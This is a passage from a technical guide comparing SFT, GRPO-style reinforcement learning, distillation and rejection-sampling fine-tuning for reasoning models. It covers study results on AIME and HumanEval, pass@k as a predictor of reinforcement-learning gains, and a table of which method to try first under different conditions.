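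| Training | AIME 2024: correct | AIME 2024: wrong | HumanEval: correct | HumanEval: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 88.2 | 23.6 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 46.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| SFT | 22.2 | 82.2 | 48.9 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 3.5 |

Matsutani and colleagues conclude that SFT adds new correct solutions and reinforcement learning then removes wrong ones. This fits the AIME results well, which come from models with 1.5 billion parameters. But on HumanEval, a programming benchmark tested with 7-billion-parameter models, SFT alone removed most of the wrong groups, and the reinforcement learning that followed also removed nearly half of the correct ones.

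The counts also partly reflect accuracy, since a model that solves a problem in only 10 of 256 attempts can't have more than 10 groups of correct responses. The published models differed in training data and amount of computation, so the differences between rows are not due to the method alone.

The SFT model with the highest score can be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning, as Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2026) found in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU-hours. Training only on short examples could raise the score after SFT, but it often led to worse results after GRPO than training on a mixture of lengths. In some cases, reinforcement learning gave substantially worse results when it started from a model that SFT had improved than when it started from the base model.

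GRPO can learn much more from one model's responses than from another's, even when the models have the same accuracy. Suppose one model always solves half of the questions and never solves the others, while another solves every question half the time. Both score 50%. The first model's groups of responses are always all correct or all incorrect, whereas 99% of the second model's groups of eight contain both correct and incorrect responses. The models differ in pass@k, which stays at 50% for the first as $k$ grows and approaches 100% for the second.

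This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that pass@k with many attempts predicted the results after reinforcement learning much better than the score after SFT did. The loss on held-out rationales also predicted them well. A rising loss is a sign that the model is memorising its examples and may produce less varied responses for GRPO to compare.

The SFT stage can also be small. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that minimal examples teaching only the form of a response were enough for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and that reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. In the earlier experiment with o3-mini's solutions, two examples also helped, but larger sets helped more.

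### Which method to try first

The conditions in the table can overlap, and most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

| Conditions | Method to try first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model almost never succeeds, but good rationales exist | SFT | GRPO has too few correct responses to reinforce |
| The model is small and a much stronger model is available | Distillation | The stronger model has already found useful strategies |
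| The model sometimes succeeds and a checker is available, but good rationales are not | GRPO | It learns from both successes and failures |
| The same, but with software only for SFT | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning with frequent new samples | It needs no policy gradient, and new samples reflect the model's progress |
| The model rambles or gives answers the checker can't read | A short SFT stage, then GRPO | The checker needs an answer to score |
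| After SFT, attempts at the same question still get different rewards | GRPO | Most groups give a training signal |
| After SFT, the model makes the same mistake every time | More or better demonstrations | Unanimous groups give no training signal |
| The model must keep its other skills | GRPO or rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with tests of those skills | The training texts stay close to what the model already writes |
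| No checker is available, but good examples are | SFT, possibly followed by training with a judge | SFT needs no reward |
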